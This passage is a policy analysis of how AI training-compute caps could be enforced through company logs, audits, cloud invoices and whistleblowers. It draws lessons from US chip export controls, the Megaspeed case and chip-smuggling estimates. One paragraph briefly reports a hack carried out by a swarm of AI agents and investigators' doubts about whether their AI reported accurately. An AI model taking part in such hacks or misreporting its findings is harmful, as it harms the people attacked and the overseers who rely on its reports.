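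A share limit has an advantage over a cap on training runs. Lifland points out that if a government only delays training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods. Progress could then jump when the government allows the next large run, or a rival could steal the methods and use them first. An alternative is to let companies use only older models for their AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a share limit as about equal to this or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Under either policy, auditors would need to account for a company's compute, because the company could otherwise run a newer model on chips they did not know about.

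To enforce a cap in FLOP, the auditors would also need to know which model each research job is training, and the proposed log has no field for this. They could try to infer it from the links between jobs, but it would be simpler to require the company to record which model each job started from and which one it produced. The auditors could then add up the compute for each model, much as flexHEGs would do automatically.

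### What a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They worry mainly that a company might use compute that its records don't cover or classify capabilities work as something else. A company could do either without lying outright, so Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they do neither. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under this pressure.

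If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company reporting 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%. That would still be a large cut from 66%, so the error matters fairly little for a share limit. It matters much more for a cap on training runs, because 6% of a large company's compute is a lot of computation. The table shows how long the hidden 6% would take to reach each cap if the company put all of it into one run:

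| Company's H100-equivalents | Hidden 6% | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 48 days | 16 months | 132 years |
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 5 days | 48 days | 13 years |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 12 hours | 5 days | 16 months |

So an audit that is adequate for a cap of 10^27 FLOP at a company with 100,000 chips could be inadequate at one with a million. The largest companies would need more accurate audits, or the authority would have to watch their biggest clusters separately.

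The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed system. It is a percentage of the chips known to the auditors, so it does not cover a data centre missing from their list. It can hold only if the auditors know of nearly all the chips the company can use, including those it rents and those partners use on its behalf.

Classification is another source of error. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect definition, and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss something that speeds up AI. Their simplest option is to count everything an AI company does. A cap on training runs avoids much of this difficulty because an auditor has to decide only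 whether a job contributed to a particular model, not why the company ran it.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests another way to avoid judging researchers' motives. A company would have to use a share of its compute, such as 25%, for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors.

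Auditors would also have to analyse a large volume of records. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 analysing the evidence with AI, and its investigators still worried about whether their AI was reporting accurately. Reading every transcript at a large developer would cost far more. Compute auditors could work mostly with chip-hours and read only a sample of transcripts, but classification would still depend partly on AI.

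Current audits fall well short of what the 6% would require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors who make extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that can withstand deception. A cap would need close to the top level if the developer had much to gain from breaking it. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods of evaluating them. This is less of a problem for counting chip-hours than for judging whether a model is dangerous.

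### Evidence from outside the company

Cloud providers keep billing records that the developer does not control. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these providers should have legal obligations related to their customers' AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so a regulator could compare their logs with their providers' invoices. The regulator would need invoices from every large provider, because a developer could otherwise rent chips for a forbidden run from one that the regulator had overlooked.

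Google is a harder case because it owns its data centres, which makes it both the provider and the developer. The regulator could instead ask Broadcom how many chips it had shipped to Google. A chip supplier's records can help establish a company's total compute, but not how the company allocated it.

Electricity bills can help check whether chips were idle. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 33.6 gigawatt-hours in two weeks if all the chips are working. If 7,000 are switched off, consumption should be up to 2.4 gigawatt-hours lower. A regulator could notice that difference if it knew the site's normal consumption well, though hot weather and changes in the workload also affect the bill. But a chip that is serving customers can use as much power as one that is training a model, so a regulator cannot tell from the bill how the company used its working chips.

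Employees can report forbidden runs. AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify a company's compute allocation if the government imposed harsh penalties, although it would prefer auditors with extensive access. If each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40% with ten such people and 92% with 50. The real chances are probably lower, since colleagues on a secret project tend to share loyalties and fears. AI may also reduce the number of witnesses. Dean and Larsen's log has a field for the AI agent that started a job, and a run managed mostly by agents needs fewer people.

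A forbidden model might be worth more to a company than any fine, but under criminal liability the manager who signs a false disclosure could go to prison and would receive only a small part of that gain. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their disclosures where false statements carry a penalty. They would begin with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a new regulation with real liability. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be punished for errors. More careful checking would not help against executives who intended to deceive, or against a group of employees who kept a project secret from them.

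### Bills in Congress

A regulator would need legal authority to demand these records and stop a run. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could reduce the profit from a forbidden training run, but a developer could still train the model and use it internally.

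The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to authorising a cap. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, rather than on compute, and somebody would have to measure those capabilities. AI Futures Project suggests combining both kinds of limit, with a regulator that tests models and then adjusts how much compute companies may use for research. The Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give the government some of the access that an audit needs.

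Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it this month, they would take effect in mid-2028, a year after firmware features could reach new chips in the early case, so for a domestic cap, the law may take longer than the hardware. Companies could use the time to build and test their records. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone develops workable enforcement first.

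### Which domestic caps could rest on records

A compute cap is credible only if there is evidence that a suspected developer does not control, enough time to act on it, and someone willing to act. The evidence could come from cloud bills, chip sales and employees, and a regulator backed by courts could act on it. Whether there would be enough time depends on the cap.

A developer with 100,000 H100s would need about 290 days to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP. To hide this, it would have to falsify about 20 fortnightly disclosures in a row, and its employees and cloud providers would have to stay silent. Records and audits look strong enough to enforce such a cap now, provided the regulator has the legal power to check them. The largest companies could exceed the cap sooner, so the regulator would need to check them more often.

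The same developer could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in three days, between one disclosure and the next. The risk of being exposed later might still deter it, but if the model could do irreversible harm, the regulator would need someone on site or limits on the cluster.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would apply to many more organisations. An organisation with 1,000 H100s could break it in 29 days, so auditing only the five companies that own most of the capacity would leave out many others. The law could still apply to them, but most would be audited only occasionally, as taxpayers are.

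A simpler rule would need less accurate records. AI Futures Project's first option is a temporary pause during which companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers. Any training would be a violation, so an auditor would not have to add up its FLOP. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose some form of pacing on American companies today with almost no preparation, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

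Audited disclosures would also give competitors some assurance, since each could see that the others were cutting back.

### Why a rival state's records are different

The same records would be much weaker evidence against a rival state. The Chinese government, whose compliance the United States would want to check, could influence a Chinese company's logs, electricity bills and auditors' licences. An employee who reported a secret run to a foreign power might be committing treason. China would have the same reasons to doubt an American company's disclosures if it suspected Washington had approved a secret run.

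A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, objects that the design would fail if a government helped its companies build data centres without the other side's knowledge. The reply accepts this but treats the problem as outside the design's scope and more political than technological. A domestic audit, by contrast, depends on the government wanting to find hidden data centres.

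Company logs could still be useful under a treaty as claims that the other state can test, for example with network taps. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for such tests are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably depend on shutdowns, inspectors and satellites.

A domestic cap could still slow a rival state without any verification there. AI Futures Project argues that the American models Chinese companies learn from would be less capable, and that there would be fewer advances to steal. That might make the cap easier to defend in Congress, but it would not show whether China was training large models of its own.

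## What export controls show about paper trails

The United States already limits other countries' computing power, mostly through paperwork. Since October 2022, BIS has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Sellers must find out who the buyer is and where the chips will go. BIS relies on this information, on sales and shipping records, and on occasional visits. These controls are the largest trial so far of limiting compute without mechanisms built into the chips, though they test paper trails on foreign buyers and a rival state more than on domestic developers.

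### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them out. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. Its customers included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

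In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it did not say how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the 50,000 as a shortfall in the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold through hardware partners. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting and may describe the same gap. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

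The Departments of Commerce and Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official side of the timeline, and Stanciuc's article supplies the events of late 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation after its own monitoring picks up suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
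| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records; Nvidia tells Bloomberg that everything is where it should be |
| December 2025 | Nvidia tells Bloomberg that it has found the missing hardware in other warehouses |
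| November 2026 | The two departments describe a criminal investigation but mention no charges against Megaspeed |

The November 2025 shipment is perhaps the worst failure in this record, because it arrived five months after Nvidia's ban. A GB300 has roughly 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so the shipment equaled about 44,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a week. Hardware partners may have bought the chips from Nvidia before the ban, which would mean Nvidia's list did not control what its partners did. Nvidia's own account is also hard to follow. In November 2025, it said it had asked the government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. It now says it had already banned all sales in June.

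The government has confirmed the investigation and the inspection. The import figures come from trade records that Bloomberg obtained. The claim that Megaspeed's chips went to China is still an allegation, based on officials' suspicions, anonymous sources and the chips Nvidia could not find.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China", and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Under questioning, he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He conceded that smuggling happens, after saying in 2025 that there was no evidence of it, but he did not concede that Megaspeed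 did it.

Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with such technology without permanent oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An authority enforcing a compute cap would have to ask the same question, because the company with the best records of who bought the chips also profits from selling them.

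### How many chips got through

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. Published estimates differ by a factor of several thousand, mainly because some researchers count only documented cases and others infer the total from trade data.

C4ADS documented 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also documented 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, the two together come to about 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

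CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written before much evidence existed, simulated two smuggling routes and estimated that a concerted effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. The simulated results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 110,000 H100-equivalents at $30,000 each, or nearly 180,000 at the price of Megaspeed's GB300s, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. These records cover only one route, and a gap in trade data can't prove what was shipped.

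The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, excluding chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the firm's model is proprietary.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) contains some of the supporting trade data. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. Many of these servers are ordinary, but those arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.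 Some of it could be legal, because the United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* apparently converts the 1.5 gigawatts at one kilowatt per chip. Cooling and other equipment would lower the number, while newer chips do more computation per watt, so 1 million to 2 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable range. The table shows how quickly each quantity could reach a cap at 40% utilisation if someone used all of it for a single run:

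| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, documented cases | 500 | 19 months | 160 years |
| CNAS, 2023 forecast for one year | 1,000 to 100,000 | 3 to 290 days | 290 days to 79 years |
| Juniewicz, Malaysian route, 2024–25 | 110,000 to 180,000 | 2 to 3 days | 5 to 9 months |
| Nanos and colleagues, trade in 2026 | 370,000 to 610,000 | 11 to 19 hours | 7 to 11 weeks |
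| Patel and colleagues, total | 1 to 2 million | 4 to 7 hours | 2 to 4 weeks |

The CNAS row treats each chip as one H100. The times for the larger totals are unrealistically short because many buyers own these chips and keep them in different places. But 1% of the chips in the highest estimate could break a cap of 10^25 FLOP within a month.

One smuggling ring sought about 7,000 chips, and that many H100s would be a serious problem for a cap of 10^25 FLOP. The Wire China describes the ring as relatively small because leading AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips for training, which is a fair comparison for a race to build the best model.

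The larger estimates are a better guide to scale than the documented cases, because smugglers try to avoid leaving records. The earlier estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 also fits a total in the hundreds of thousands or more. SemiAnalysis's figure may be right, but until someone can reproduce it, an authority could be confident only that the leak is much larger than 10,000 chips.

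### The remote-access rule

Even a perfect count of smuggled chips would not have included the chips that Megaspeed openly rented to Chinese companies. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to close this gap.

The licence requirement still applies to the export, re-export or transfer of chips, and the rule does not treat renting out computing power as an export, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Changing the use of chips already abroad can also count as a transfer, so an owner that starts serving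 such customers later may need a licence. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s, which would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected providers, but combining them for one training run could make them "linked data centres" under the rule.

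The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Sales to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

Accounts of the rule's dates differ. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. BIS filed the text for public inspection on the 16th, and the rule took effect on publication on the 19th. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the rule took effect immediately, which was three days too early. Data centres already providing significant compute to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.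 The public can comment until 19 January.

BIS will rely on paperwork to enforce these controls. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Such checks depend on buyers telling the truth or sellers noticing when they don't. In a Singapore case that Fortune (2025) reported, the authorities accused several people of misleading server suppliers about who would use the hardware. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators then had to find out whether the servers had gone any further.

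Still, the rule seems to have changed behaviour within weeks. Nanos and colleagues repeat a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. These changes required no new chip functions. Large companies with other business to protect had good reason to obey before BIS punished anyone under the rule.

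### Quotas on paper

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the export regime's closest attempt at a worldwide numerical cap. It would have sorted countries into tiers and set quotas on the advanced chips that many of them could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. BIS says the rule was never enforced. Some buyers may have changed their plans in anticipation of the quotas, but the rule provides no evidence on whether officials could have kept an accurate count of the chips.

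Licensed sales to China are only slightly more informative. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States allowed those sales in December 2025. The number is small, but slow licensing, Chinese policy or weak demand could each explain it. A ceiling on such sales would constrain only buyers who wanted more chips than it allowed, and the import total does not show how many chips buyers wanted.

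Limits on the performance of individual chips have a clearer record. Nvidia made the H20 much weaker than the H100 to stay within the rules then in force, so the limits clearly constrained what a domestic company could legally sell. They also led Nvidia to design products just within the limits, and a cap on training runs might similarly lead developers to plan runs just below the cap.

BIS has issued another control that is not in effect. In September 2025, it extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, which would make the restrictions harder to evade through subsidiaries. It suspended the rule about six weeks later, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended, better evidence of who owns a company would not help BIS enforce it.

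### Large leaks and a smaller supply

The controls clearly leaked on a scale that matters, and enforcement was slow. At least five months passed between the opening of the Megaspeed investigation and the visit to the company, and the delay could have been more than a year. According to CNAS, BIS carried out only about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide in 2021, covering every kind of controlled technology.

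Prosecutors have brought more cases since then. The two departments count 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. One investigation concerns a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect a Bangkok company of helping to divert the servers to China. These charges may deter other smugglers, but they came after the chips had moved.

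Yet the controls did constrain China. In 2023, CNAS found that AI chip prices there had risen sharply and that orders for chips just below the legal limits would take more than six months to arrive. Nvidia lobbied to sell more chips to China, which it would have had little reason to do if the controls weren't reducing its sales. Chinese companies also went to the trouble of renting chips abroad. Even if SemiAnalysis is right, 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents would be only about 3% of the 50 million that the world may have by the end of 2026.

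Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and China's own policies also affected demand. The controls probably reduced China's supply considerably but did not keep it below the level needed for frontier training. They also failed to limit smuggling to the level CNAS had hoped for, tens or hundreds of chips a year, which is well below what one AI laboratory needs.

### What carries over to a training cap

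Export controls can succeed even if many chips get through, because their purpose is to keep China behind. If smugglers divert 3% of the world's chips, the United States keeps most of its lead. A cap on training runs sets an absolute limit, which the same 3% could exceed many times over. Leaks are therefore a bigger problem for a cap of 10^25 FLOP than for export controls, though they are less of a problem for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, which takes far more chips to break.

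Both need independent evidence. In the Super Micro case, Grunewald reports that the Bangkok company received servers that would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. Someone comparing the orders with that total could have asked where the servers would go. Tom's Hardware describes a similar gap between Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity and its imports. Officials needed the figures to see these warning signs and the authority to hold up the next shipment, but no new technology.

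Sampling might have helped too. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips really were missing, inspectors who asked to see six randomly chosen chips would have had a 94% chance of picking at least one missing chip. They would have needed a list of serial numbers, prompt access to the warehouses and some way to stop the company from substituting other chips.

The failures abroad are weaker evidence about a domestic developer, which a regulator can visit without asking another government. But The Wire China reports that the ring seeking 7,000 chips intended to operate inside the United States, so a domestic developer could perhaps also buy undeclared chips through intermediaries.

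Export controls are most comparable to a cap when the buyer is foreign, because a cap would depend on many of the same licences and customer checks. The remote-access rule suggests that a seller's threat to withhold future chips can influence established data centre companies. However, the Megaspeed imports suggest that a ban by the manufacturer alone may not stop delivery.

A compute cap on a rival state would probably make the paper trail worse. Much of the evidence of smuggling comes from China's own customs records, which listed servers that Malaysia's did not. China had little reason to leave them out, because the law that the imports broke was American. If China agreed to a cap and wanted to hide chips, it would have a reason to leave them out, and investigators could lose one of their best sources.
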